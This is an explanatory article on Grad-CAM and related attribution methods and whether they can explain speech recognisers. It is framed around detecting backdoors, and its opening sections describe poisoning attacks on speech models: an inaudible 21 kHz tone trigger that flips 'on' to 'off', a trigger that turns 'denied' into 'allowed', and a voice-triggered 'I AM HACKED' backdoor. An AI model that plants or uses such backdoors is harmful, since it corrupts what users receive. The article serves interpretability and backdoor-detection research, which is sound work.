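# Explaining what drives a speech recogniser's output, and whether Grad-CAM transfers from images to audio

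## What speech recognisers, attribution maps and backdoors are

A speech recogniser is a computer program, nowadays a neural network, that converts recorded speech into words. Attribution methods score each part of a network's input by how much it contributed to the output. The scores drawn over the input make a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known attribution methods, comes from image recognition. Given a photograph and the label "dog", it marks the regions that supported the label. Part of the interest in using such methods on sound comes from security. A network can carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone hid in it during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A heatmap that marked the trigger would expose the backdoor with little effort.

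Koffas, Conti and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind in *Can You Hear It?* (2021). They trained small networks to sort one-second recordings into ten words, including "on" and "off". They added a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, to at most 80 of the training recordings (0.59% of the set) and relabelled those recordings "off". The trained network usually outputs "on" for a clean recording of "on", but outputs "off" when the tone is added.

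One wrong output does not establish that the tone caused it, although the tone is the obvious candidate. The two words share an opening vowel in many accents, and the smaller of the two convolutional networks got about one in ten clean recordings wrong before any poisoning. The totals are stronger evidence. With 80 poisoned recordings and only 20 milliseconds of tone, split into five pieces, that network gave the attacker's answer for 98.43% of the recordings that contained the tone. Its accuracy on clean recordings hardly changed (90.14%, against 90.13% without poisoning).

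Koffas and colleagues also ran the network on a phone and played it a one-second tone from nearby speakers. In a quiet room with nobody speaking, the attack worked every time at distances up to 1.5 metres, so the tone alone was enough. When somebody said one of the other nine words over the tone, the success rate dropped significantly, which may reflect a weakness of the attack or of the loudspeakers. It therefore makes sense to ask how much the word and the tone each contributed when a recording contains both.

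Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker takes a few training recordings *x*, adds the trigger *ε* to get *x* + *ε*, and changes the label to a chosen target. Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022), in *Going In Style*, call this a dirty-label attack. In the clean-label version, the attacker poisons only recordings that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the audio against the labels finds nothing wrong. The result is measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's output, and by the loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

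### From waveform to output

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. A recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so one with 16,000 readings a second cannot contain a 21 kHz tone. Koffas and colleagues therefore converted their recordings to 44,100 readings a second. The conversion added no sound above 8 kHz, so the tone was alone in that part of the spectrum, which probably made it easy to learn.

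Some networks take the waveform directly, but more often a program first converts it into a spectrogram, a picture of sound energy with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, measures the energy at each frequency in each window, and lays the results side by side. In the tone experiments, each window lasted 25 milliseconds and began 10 milliseconds after the previous one, so a second of audio became roughly 100 time steps, or frames. Speech systems usually group the frequencies into mel bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, to roughly match human hearing.

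The networks in these experiments received a further compression of the spectrogram, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). If *E*₁ to *E*_M are the energies in the *M* mel bands of one frame, the *n*-th coefficient is, up to a scaling factor,

*c*_n = Σ_m log *E*_m · cos(π*n*(*m* − ½)/*M*), with *m* running from 1 to *M*.

Each MFCC is a sum over all the bands and describes the overall shape of the spectrum, so a tone confined to one band changes nearly every coefficient in its frame. A heatmap over MFCCs can show when something mattered, but its vertical axis does not show pitch.

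A continuous 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five windows, while the same tone split into five separate 4-millisecond pieces overlaps up to 15. Koffas and colleagues say the split tone did better in the smaller network because it overlaps more windows.

### Keyword classifiers and transcription models

The network in the opening case is a keyword classifier. It computes a score for each word in a fixed list, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable word. An attribution method can start from a single number, the score for "off", and work back to the recording.

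A transcription model turns speech of any length into a sequence of tokens, which may be letters, parts of words or whole words. Many such models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time, and each token depends on the audio and on the tokens already written. The probability of a transcript *y* given audio *x* is then a product,

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) · P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) · P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) · …

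Each token has its own score to explain, and that score may depend partly on the text before it. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, found that earlier attribution methods for speech-to-text models did not account for the influence of that text.

Transcription models come in four main families. Models based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assign a probability to each token and to a "blank" at every frame. Merging repeated tokens and then deleting blanks turns a frame-by-frame string into a transcript. The transcript's score is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that reduce to it. For example, six different three-frame strings reduce to the transcript "a". Transducers add a network that takes the tokens output so far as input, and at each step the model either outputs another token or moves on to the next frame.

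In encoder-decoder models, such as OpenAI's Whisper, an encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors. A decoder then generates the text, using cross-attention weights that set how much it draws on each vector for each token. Speech language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, feed the vectors from an audio encoder into a large language model, which generates the transcript as it would any other reply.

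Backdoor papers do not always distinguish keyword classification from transcription. Koffas and colleagues define automatic speech recognition as turning speech into text, then test classifiers that sort one-second clips into 10 or 30 words. *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021), a master's thesis with experiments on the same dataset, mostly calls the task sound recognition. The abbreviation "ASR" is also ambiguous, since it stands for both automatic speech recognition and attack success rate.

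The loose naming matters because some results do not carry over from one kind of system to the other. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports backdoor experiments on speech language models across several tasks. Transcription was the only task in which the attacker had to repeat the trigger through the whole recording, because a single trigger could not corrupt the output for distant frames. In emotion recognition, which gives one label per recording, repetition lowered the attack's success by about 10%. In the keyword classifier, unlike in transcription, 20 milliseconds of tone determined the output for the whole clip.

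A backdoor trigger that changes only one word of a transcript can still do damage. *GhostWord* (2026) describes an attack in which a trigger laid over one spoken word replaces only that word in the transcript, so that "denied" becomes "allowed". The same paper describes research on backdoors in speech recognition as limited compared with the work on classification. *TrojanModel* also presents an attack on speech transcription systems, and Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, tied environmental sounds to whole target phrases in Whisper.

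Backdoors also behave differently from one transcription model to another. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a particular person's voice, and the backdoored model is meant to write "I AM HACKED" when that person speaks. The larger of two Qwen2.5-Omni models had the highest success rate, 92.4%. It also wrote the phrase for 19.46% of the clean recordings in FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark, so an investigator who found the phrase in its transcript could not assume that the target speaker had been talking. Whisper-medium and Nvidia's Parakeet never wrote the phrase for clean FLEURS recordings.

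### Attribution and the deletion test

Suppose a recording has parts *x*₁ to *x*_d, such as frames or spectrogram cells, and *f*(*x*) is the model's score for a chosen output. An attribution is a list of numbers *s*₁ to *s*_d, where *s*_i measures how much part *x*_i contributed to *f*(*x*). Most of the methods discussed for speech belong to two families.

Gradient methods use the derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*_i, the rate at which the score changes when part *i* changes very slightly. They need only one or a few backward passes through the network, but Fucci and colleagues note that they can be unstable and sensitive to noise. Perturbation methods remove or alter parts of the input, run the model again and measure the change, in the simplest case *s*_i = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *i*). They work with any architecture and cost far more. A spectrogram of 100 frames and 40 bands has 4,000 cells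 and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations to remove, so in practice these methods group cells into patches and try a random sample. (Two further families exist. One passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules, and the other trains a second network to produce the explanations.)

The two main families of attribution method can disagree about the same recording, because one measures the effect of changing the input slightly and the other measures the effect of removing part of it. With the phone right beside the laptop that played the tone, and nobody speaking, the backdoored classifier gave its target word an average probability of 99.36%. The derivative of a probability *p* with respect to the score behind it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.006 at *p* = 0.9936. A gradient taken from the probability would thus be about 40 times smaller than at *p* = 0.5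 when the tone's influence was strongest, although removing the tone would still change the output drastically. Implementations often avoid this problem by taking the gradient of the score instead.

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model relies on, and plausible if it convinces people. With clean speech the two often go together, but with a backdoor an attribution can be plausible without being faithful. If the backdoor's tone made the classifier output "off", a heatmap that marks the vowel is wrong, but it looks sensible to anyone who knows the word, which makes it more misleading.

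The deletion test is a common check on faithfulness. The experimenter ranks the parts of the input by attribution, removes the top-ranked ones and runs the model again. If the score for the original output falls quickly, that counts in favour of the attribution. In the tone case, the experimenter could erase the vowel that the heatmap marked. If the network still outputs "off", the heatmap did not mark what the output depended on. If erasing the highest frequencies instead brings back "on", the output depended on something in those frequencies. Fucci and colleagues use the deletion test to judge explanations of transcripts and translations, where every token has a score.

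### The claim that nobody adapted these methods

Grad-CAM is an established way to look for backdoors in image classifiers. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers for images, uses it to compare poisoned models with clean ones. Grad-CAM and similar methods have reportedly not been adapted to speech recognition.

No known source makes the claim in that form. *Can You Hear It?* is not the source, since it never mentions Grad-CAM. Koffas and colleagues did plot the attention weights of one of their networks, a recurrent model with an attention layer, for a poisoned recording of the word "on". With 200 poisoned training recordings, the weights did not highlight the tone, possibly because the model had barely learned the backdoor. Published statements about the field are milder than the claim. Fucci and colleagues wrote of "only a few preliminary works" on speech recognition,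 and Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification* (2025), called explainability for speech "comparatively underexplored".

Several adaptations of attribution methods count against the broad version. Fucci and colleagues review the first two.

- 2016: Mandel covered spectrograms with noise, apart from randomly placed bubbles, and recorded which words the recogniser still got right.
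- 2018 and 2020: Trinh and colleagues, then Kavaki and Mandel, trained a second network to add as much noise as possible without spoiling the transcript.
- 2022: *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) carried gradient and perturbation methods over from image recognition to DeepSpeech, a transcription model.
- 2024: SPES, the method of Fucci and colleagues, produced a separate heatmap for every token of a transcript.
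- 2025: Wu's thesis adapted LIME, a general perturbation method, to transcription and to the recognition of single speech sounds.
- 2026: *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, listed speech recognition among the tasks to which researchers had applied approaches similar to Grad-CAM.

So the claim is false if "Grad-CAM-style" means any method that draws a heatmap over the input, but more defensible if it means Grad-CAM itself on a transcription model. Most of the entries above are perturbation methods, which do not need the convolutional layers that Grad-CAM works on, and the 2026 paper's phrase "similar approaches" does not show that anyone used Grad-CAM unchanged. The list has even less on backdoors. The closest entry is the 2022 study, which proposed using attributions to detect adversarial audio, meaning recordings altered to fool a model. Those attacks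 change only the recording, whereas a backdoor's trigger works because of what the attacker did to the model in training.

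## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap and what it assumes

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, explains the output of a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network slides small filters across its input. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. In a keyword classifier, one channel might respond to a vowel and another to a burst of high-pitched sound. The layers after the last convolution combine the feature maps into a score for each word. Grad-CAM estimates how much each channel matters to one of those scores and adds up the feature maps, weighted by these estimates.

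### The algorithm

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method for images. It has five steps.

1. Pick a class and take its score *y*, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Pick a convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute the derivative ∂*y*/∂*A*_k(*i*, *j*) at every position of every feature map *A*_k.
3. Average the derivatives over the *Z* positions of each map to get one weight per channel: *a*_k = (1/*Z*) Σ_i Σ_j ∂*y*/∂*A*_k(*i*, *j*).
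4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: *L* = max(0, Σ_k *a*_k *A*_k).
5. Enlarge *L* to the size of the input and lay it over the input as a heatmap.

Grad-CAM uses the class score before the softmax to keep other classes out of the calculation, since a class's probability falls whenever another class's score rises. It uses the last convolutional layer because the channels there respond to whole parts of objects, while earlier channels respond to edges and textures, and because the layer's maps still have rows and columns, which the fully connected layers after it lose. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to progressively earlier layers, the heatmaps located the object less accurately.

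The averaging in step 3 reduces everything the network does after the chosen layer to one number per channel. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a partial linearization, meaning that the map is computed as if the rest of the network were a weighted sum.

Step 4 drops the negative values because they probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this step by drawing a box around the brightest region of the heatmap and comparing it with the object's true position. The error rate was 59.65% with the step and 74.98% without it. This is good evidence that dropping negative values helps locate objects, but weaker evidence that it helps explain the network's output, because a network may rely on something other than the object.

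The heatmap has to be enlarged because the feature maps are small. In the original paper's networks, they were 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square in an image 224 pixels wide.

### A worked example

Suppose someone plays a recording of "on", with a trigger at the end, to a backdoored keyword classifier. The example is invented and much smaller than any real network. The last convolutional layer has two channels, and each feature map has 2 frequency rows and 3 time columns (a semicolon starts a new row):

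*A*₁ = [0 2 0; 0 1 0]

*A*₂ = [1 0 0; 1 0 4]

Channel 1 responds to the vowel in the middle. Channel 2 responds weakly to the start of the recording and strongly to the trigger in the last column. If the average gradients for "on" are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is

0.5*A*₁ − 0.25*A*₂ = [−0.25 1 0; −0.25 0.5 −1],

and clipping leaves [0 1 0; 0 0.5 0]. If the average gradients for "off" are −0.1 and 0.6, the sum is

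−0.1*A*₁ + 0.6*A*₂ = [0.6 −0.2 0; 0.6 −0.1 2.4],

which becomes [0.6 0 0; 0.6 0 2.4].

The trigger does not appear in the first heatmap and makes up two-thirds of the second, although both come from the same recording and forward pass. An investigator who made a heatmap only for the spoken word would see a bright vowel and no sign of the trigger.

Before clipping, the map for "on" did show the trigger, as the −1 in the last column. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a counterfactual version of the method, which reverses the sign of the gradients to show what counts against a class. For "on", this version gives [0.25 0 0; 0.25 0 1], where the trigger is brightest.

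### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) presented in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM needs a network with a particular ending. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and one linear layer multiplies the averages by class weights *w*_k and adds them. Leaving out any constant term, the class score is

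*y* = Σ_k *w*_k · (1/*Z*) Σ_i Σ_j *A*_k(*i*, *j*) = (1/*Z*) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k *w*_k *A*_k(*i*, *j*).

The second form only reorders the sums, which splits the score exactly into one contribution per position. The CAM heatmap is *M* = Σ_k *w*_k *A*_k, and its cells add up to the score, apart from the factor 1/*Z*.

In such a network, the derivative of *y* is *w*_k/*Z* at every position of map *k*. Averaging therefore leaves it unchanged, and before clipping, Grad-CAM's heatmap is the same as CAM's up to scale. Unlike CAM, Grad-CAM also runs on networks with other endings. To use CAM on standard image networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers and retrain, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases.

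If the invented classifier ends this way, its scores are the sums of the unclipped cells, 0 for "on" and 3.3 for "off", so it outputs "off". Changing the trigger's 4 to a 0 raises the score for "on" to 1 and lowers the score for "off" to 0.9. The output becomes "on", so the heatmap for "off" correctly showed that the trigger decided the original output.

### Four assumptions

Anyone who reads a Grad-CAM heatmap as an explanation assumes that:

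1. there is one score to explain;
2. a position in the layer corresponds to a position in the input;
3. one average gradient per channel is a fair weight for the whole feature map;
4. a person can read the result.

The CAM architecture guarantees only the assumption about averaging. The others can fail there too.

Even a classifier that outputs one word offers a choice of scores. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out what happens if *y* is the probability of a class instead of its score before the softmax. Write *E*_c for the unclipped Grad-CAM map of class *c* and *p*_c for its probability. The map for the probability is then

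*p*_c Σ_k *p*_k (*E*_c − *E*_k), with *k* running over the other classes.

It therefore shows what favours the class over its rivals. In the example with two words, the difference between the maps for "off" and "on" is [0.85 −1.2 0; 0.85 −0.6 3.4]. The 3.4 is the trigger's whole effect on the choice: it adds 2.4 to "off" and takes 1 from "on". (After clipping and scaling to a common maximum this map happens to look the same as the one for "off", so only the numbers reveal the difference.)

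A map computed from the probability fades out when the network is nearly certain, which is a usual drawback of probability gradients. In Cai's example, a network classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The probability map failed to mark the animal, while the map for the raw score marked it correctly. Cai's remedy is to compute the map from the sum of the raw score and the logarithm of the probability.

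Software can make this choice without the user noticing. *SignalGrad-CAM* (Pe, Buonocore and colleagues, 2025) adapts Grad-CAM to one-dimensional signals, for which the heatmap is a list of values over time. When a model returns only probabilities, the package recovers the raw score as ln *p* plus a constant, on the grounds that the constant disappears from the gradient. With a softmax, however, the added term is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores, which changes with the feature maps and so affects the gradient. For such models, the package in effect explains the target class relative to the other classes.

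Grad-CAM can also produce a convincing map when the wrong class is chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, although the network gave both classes almost no probability. The paper presents this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it is a warning for someone looking for a backdoor, because the map for the spoken word can look convincing even when the output has nothing to do with that word. *CASE* (2025) reports that, for some networks, many methods of this family produce nearly identical maps for different classes, so comparing "on" with "off" would reveal little.

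Grad-CAM makes the assumption about position when it enlarges the map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but defends it on the grounds that convolutional networks preserve local information. Each cell of a feature map depends on a limited patch of the input, its receptive field, and neighbouring cells have neighbouring patches. But the patches overlap, and each is larger than the square that its cell covers in the heatmap. In the invented example, the enlarged map places the trigger in the last third of the recording, but the cell's receptive field could extend well before that.

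A bright spot in an unexpected place is therefore hard to interpret. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a silicon wafer with a cluster of defects at its centre. A DenseNet, a common image network, classified it correctly, but Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left corner. A standard DenseNet has the CAM ending, so averaging probably did not cause this, at least if the auditors used the last convolutional layer. We cannot tell from the map alone whether it misplaced the evidence or the network used something in that corner.

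### What averaging loses

Outside the CAM architecture, a network can treat one channel differently at different positions, which Grad-CAM's single weight per channel cannot express. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) point out that Grad-CAM can only copy or invert the pattern of each channel's feature map. If the gradients would shrink one part of the map and reverse the sign of another, averaging them loses that difference.

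A second invented classifier has the same two feature maps, but its final layer has a separate weight for every position. For "off", the weights on *A*₁ are −0.1 everywhere and the weights on *A*₂ are [1.8 0 0; 1.8 0 0]. The score for "off" is again 3.3. The average weight on *A*₂ is again 0.6, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as before, with two-thirds of it on the trigger. But this classifier gives the trigger no weight when it scores "off", so erasing the trigger would leave that score at 3.3.

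Averaging can also hide a trigger that matters. If the weight on *A*₂ is 0.8 at the trigger and −0.4 at the other five positions, the average is −0.2. The trigger adds 3.2 to the score, but Grad-CAM gives it a negative value and clips it to zero. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes this weakness in images, where averaging produces coarse maps that miss small or low-contrast features. The example here is an extreme case in which the small feature is a short trigger.

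Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau examined how much this matters in a trained network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). They trained an image network with some connections fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows could not affect its output. It still classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction. They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the part that could affect the output and another of the same kind in the bottom rows that could not.

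A correct heatmap would be blank in the dead zone. To measure the error, Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squares) of the heatmap within the zone by that of the whole heatmap. Grad-CAM scored about 22%. A perfectly even heatmap would score 49%, so Grad-CAM partly reflected the block, but it regularly marked an animal that could not affect the network's output. The researchers also proved that, for a simple network with random weights and enough filters, Grad-CAM is on average positive wherever the image contains some activity, whether or not the network uses that part.

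### What the later variants change

Nearly all later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that most differ in how they set the weights, which layer they use and how they test the result. The table lists the main variants, with the dead-zone scores that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured on their two sets of images.

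| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Dead-zone score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each channel | 22.7 and 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 and 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting positions with high activation more | 23.8 and 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map serves as a mask on the input | 19.9 and 18.5 |
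| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the class score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 and 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at every position | 0 and 0 |
| LayerCAM | Separate gradient at every position, negative gradients dropped | not tested |

Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, without averaging the gradients first. It computes *L* = max(0, Σ_k (∂*y*/∂*A*_k) · *A*_k) cell by cell. For the second invented classifier, it gives the correct map, [1.8 0 0; 1.8 0 0]. Draelos and Carin prove that, for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, a map taken at the last convolutional layer shows exactly the positions that raise the score. They offer no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers.

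HiResCAM solves the averaging problem but not the position problem. In the dead-zone experiment, it left 61% of the image blank, although the dead zone covered only 24%. The blank pixels outside the dead zone did influence the network, through the large receptive fields of cells higher up, but the heatmap showed their influence at those cells' positions.

LayerCAM also works position by position, but it drops negative gradients before adding up the channels. Eshghi and colleagues say it produces usable maps from earlier layers, which show finer detail. But without negative gradients, evidence against a class in one channel can't cancel evidence for it in another. Cai therefore argues for clipping negative values after the sum, as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do.

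Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces gradients with perturbation. It enlarges each feature map, uses it to mask the input, and runs the network again to measure the class score. Ablation-CAM deletes one feature map at a time. Both measure a real change in the output, but they still give each channel a single weight, so they have the same fault. In the second invented classifier, deleting *A*₂ lowers the score for "off" by 3.6, so Ablation-CAM would give that channel a large weight and mark the trigger as the brightest point. Both methods are also slow because they need one forward pass per channel. Cai reports that Score-CAM took over 32 hours on 50,000 images, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes with the same network.

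The variant *Grad-CAM++* (2017) is designed for images that contain several instances of an object, but it is not better in general. On all four ResNets that Cai tested, which have the CAM ending, the class probability fell slightly less when the network was given only what Grad-CAM had marked than when it was given only what Grad-CAM++ had marked (13.84% against 14.27% on ResNet-50). Finer-CAM, another variant, covered in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, explains the difference between a class and a similar rival, like the subtraction of "on" from "off" above. This is probably more useful for investigating a backdoor, provided the investigator knows which rival to choose.

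### Whether a person can read the map

The evidence that people can read these maps comes from photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, explanations of images that contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each explanation depicted. They tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than plain Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guided Grad-CAM produces a sharper image by multiplying the heatmap by a detailed picture of pixel gradients. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with an older gradient method.

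A better argument for Grad-CAM is that it helped find a fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the images by gender, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%. The diagnosis depended on a person recognising a face under the bright patch. A patch on a spectrogram has no outline that people can recognise in this way, and most people could not say which sound it covers without playing it.

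People also tend to prefer Grad-CAM's heatmaps to more accurate ones. Draelos and Carin showed Mechanical Turk workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, one by Grad-CAM and one by HiResCAM, from a network for which HiResCAM is provably exact. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object must never be used to test an explanation, because the network may have used something other than the object.

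The overlay can also mislead. In the wafer audit, some Grad-CAM maps seemed to change with the type of defect, mostly because the wafers showed through a nearly fixed blob. A spectrogram under a semi-transparent heatmap could create the same illusion, so it helps to look at the heatmap alone first.

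## Grad-CAM on models that give one label per recording

Grad-CAM's five steps run unchanged on a convolutional network that classifies spectrograms, because the network computes one score per class and its feature maps have rows for frequency and columns for time. The enlarged map fits over the spectrogram as it would over a photograph.

Some audio networks slide their filters along time only. For these, the SignalGrad-CAM package of Pe and colleagues averages the gradients over time steps instead of grid positions. The heatmap can show when something mattered, but not at what pitch. Even a map with two axes can be uninformative along one of them. Pe and colleagues ran their package on a two-dimensional network for electrocardiograms, which record the heart through 12 leads. The map gave every lead the same score because of the shape of the network's filters. A reader who did not know this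 might conclude that all 12 leads had mattered equally.

In another example from Pe and colleagues, a network labelled a recording "keys jangling", and the heatmap was brightest in the last part. When they listened to the recording, they heard jangling at the end. This is close to the easiest case, with one label and a sound that anyone can recognise. The match shows only that the map is plausible, because a network that relied on some other sound at the end of the recording could have produced the same map.

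Researchers applied other attribution methods to audio classifiers earlier. In *AudioMNIST* (2018), Becker and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a rule-based method, on networks that classified spoken digits and the speaker's gender. The network that classified gender from spectrograms relied mainly on differences at low frequencies, which makes sense because men's voices are usually lower. Networks trained on raw waveforms relied on a small fraction of the input.

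A bright region in a Grad-CAM map may not be specific to the labelled class. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) compares maps for an AI-generated clip and an edited clip of the same song. The maps partly overlap, and the paper warns that a high value does not mark a region as uniquely AI-generated or uniquely edited.

### A test with two speakers

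Speaker recognition allows a better test, because an experimenter can decide where the evidence for each answer lies. Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, joined one second of one person's speech to one second of another's. They gave the combined spectrogram to a convolutional network that identifies speakers and made a heatmap for each person. If the method works, most of the heatmap should lie on the left for the first speaker and on the right for the second.

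They did this with Grad-CAM and LayerCAM at the first and last of the network's four blocks of layers. They also ran a deletion test on ordinary recordings. A higher masking score in this test means that the network's accuracy fell sooner.

| Heatmap | Share on the left, first speaker chosen (%) | Share on the left, second speaker chosen (%) | Masking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, first block | 50.36 | 53.29 | 10.14 |
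| Grad-CAM, last block | 76.30 | 19.57 | 10.12 |
| LayerCAM, first block | 51.68 | 46.10 | 15.50 |
| LayerCAM, last block | 57.66 | 48.18 | 9.52 |

Only Grad-CAM at the last block clearly followed the chosen speaker. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM can work on speech, although it comes from a single pair of speakers. The task was also fairly easy, since each voice filled a whole second and the two never overlapped.

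The masking scores did not match how well the maps distinguished the speakers. Grad-CAM scored the same at both blocks, although its first-block map did not distinguish them. LayerCAM scored best at the first block, where its map barely distinguished them. Xu and colleagues suspect that their masking test is biased. Maps from the last block are coarse and often cover silence, while maps from the first block follow the formants, the vocal tract resonances that distinguish vowels. Blanking the same number of cells therefore removes more speech with a first-block map.

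As with images, a late layer seems better for finding which part of the input supports an answer, and an early one for showing fine detail.

### Words spoken by people with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder, usually caused by a stroke, in which people may pause, mispronounce words or fail to find them. In *Advanced Grad-CAM Extensions for Interpretable Aphasia Speech Keyword Classification*, Usha and Alex (2024) trained two convolutional networks on 1,758 recordings of 15 words, such as "octopus" and "stethoscope". The networks reached 97.73% and 98.24% accuracy with extra training data made by altering the recordings.

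They then compared Grad-CAM with four variants of their own. The most successful, Enhanced Directional Grad-CAM, keeps gradients only where both the gradient and the activation are positive, averages them, and smooths the result. Disturbing the regions it marked lowered confidence by 0.88 in one network and 0.87 in the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 for ordinary Grad-CAM.

So the regions that Grad-CAM marked probably mattered, and the variant's regions may have mattered more. But the score does not take account of how much of the spectrogram a map marks, and a map that marks more has an advantage. The comparison also lacks random regions of equal size. Usha and Alex report that some scores varied noticeably between batches of test recordings, so they averaged them. (Their third measure, sufficiency, is hard to interpret, because the printed formula cannot give a value between 0 and 100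 for any one recording, yet the reported scores run from 71 to 82.5.)

Usha and Alex's follow-up, *AQFormer* (2026), used 960 recordings from 93 speakers and a model built on WavLM, a large network pretrained on speech. The model correctly classified 96.61% of the recordings from 11 unseen speakers. The system makes one heatmap for the chosen word and another for the speaker's errors. To make the second, it multiplies the gradients by an "aphasia filter" that marks pauses, irregular word boundaries and mispronounced phonemes (the basic sound units of a language, such as the "k" and "t" in "cactus").

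Usha and Alex compared the error heatmap with the places where the speaker had gone wrong. They found these reference locations by forced alignment, in which a program matches a transcript to the audio and estimates when each phoneme starts and ends. They measured overlap by intersection over union, which is the time marked in both the heatmap and the reference, divided by the time marked in at least one of them. The heatmap scored 0.150 without the filter and 0.721 with it. The filter alone scored 0.472, and it still scored 0.405 with its values shuffled in time.

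The score of 0.721 is partly circular, because the filter uses the same kind of alignment errors that define the right answer. The abstract's figure of 0.461 for locating errors measures only the filter. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives 0.712 and 0.807 for the filtered map, and 0.470 for the unfiltered one on mispronounced words.

The low score without the filter doesn't show that the heatmap was wrong, either. A network that has to identify the intended word should probably rely on the parts that the speaker pronounced correctly. The measure also gives small maps low scores. If the errors covered 60 frames and a map marked only 9 frames, all of them errors, it would score 9/60, or 0.15.

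Usha and Alex tested the heatmap for the chosen word more fairly. They deleted the parts it ranked highest, and the network's confidence as they did so averaged 0.38, compared with 0.48 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Integrated Grad-CAM, an existing variant, scored 0.39, so it already provided most of the improvement.

### Models that rate speech quality

Some models give a recording a rating instead of a class, so Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the class score. *A Robust, Explainable, and Efficient Deep Metric for Speech and General Audio* (2026) takes the gradient of |5 − *q*|, where *q* is the predicted rating and 5 means clean audio. The heatmap therefore marks whatever lowers the rating. It comes from the first convolutional layer because this network's inputs already measure different kinds of distortion, though according to the paper the choice of layer is open to discussion.

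In *XSQ-AST*, Heritage, Resti and colleagues (2026) adapted Grad-CAM to an audio spectrogram transformer, which cuts the spectrogram into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. This network lacks the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM normally uses, so they averaged gradients across the last transformer layer and treated the worst rating, 1, as the class to explain.

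Forty listeners marked the faulty parts of 30 samples of synthetic speech. The median correlation over time between the heatmap and the listeners' marks was 0.403 for Grad-CAM and 0.444 for attention rollout, which traces attention weights back through the layers. Grad-CAM did well on overall quality (0.649) and loudness (0.625), but poorly on colouration, an unnatural tone (0.088).

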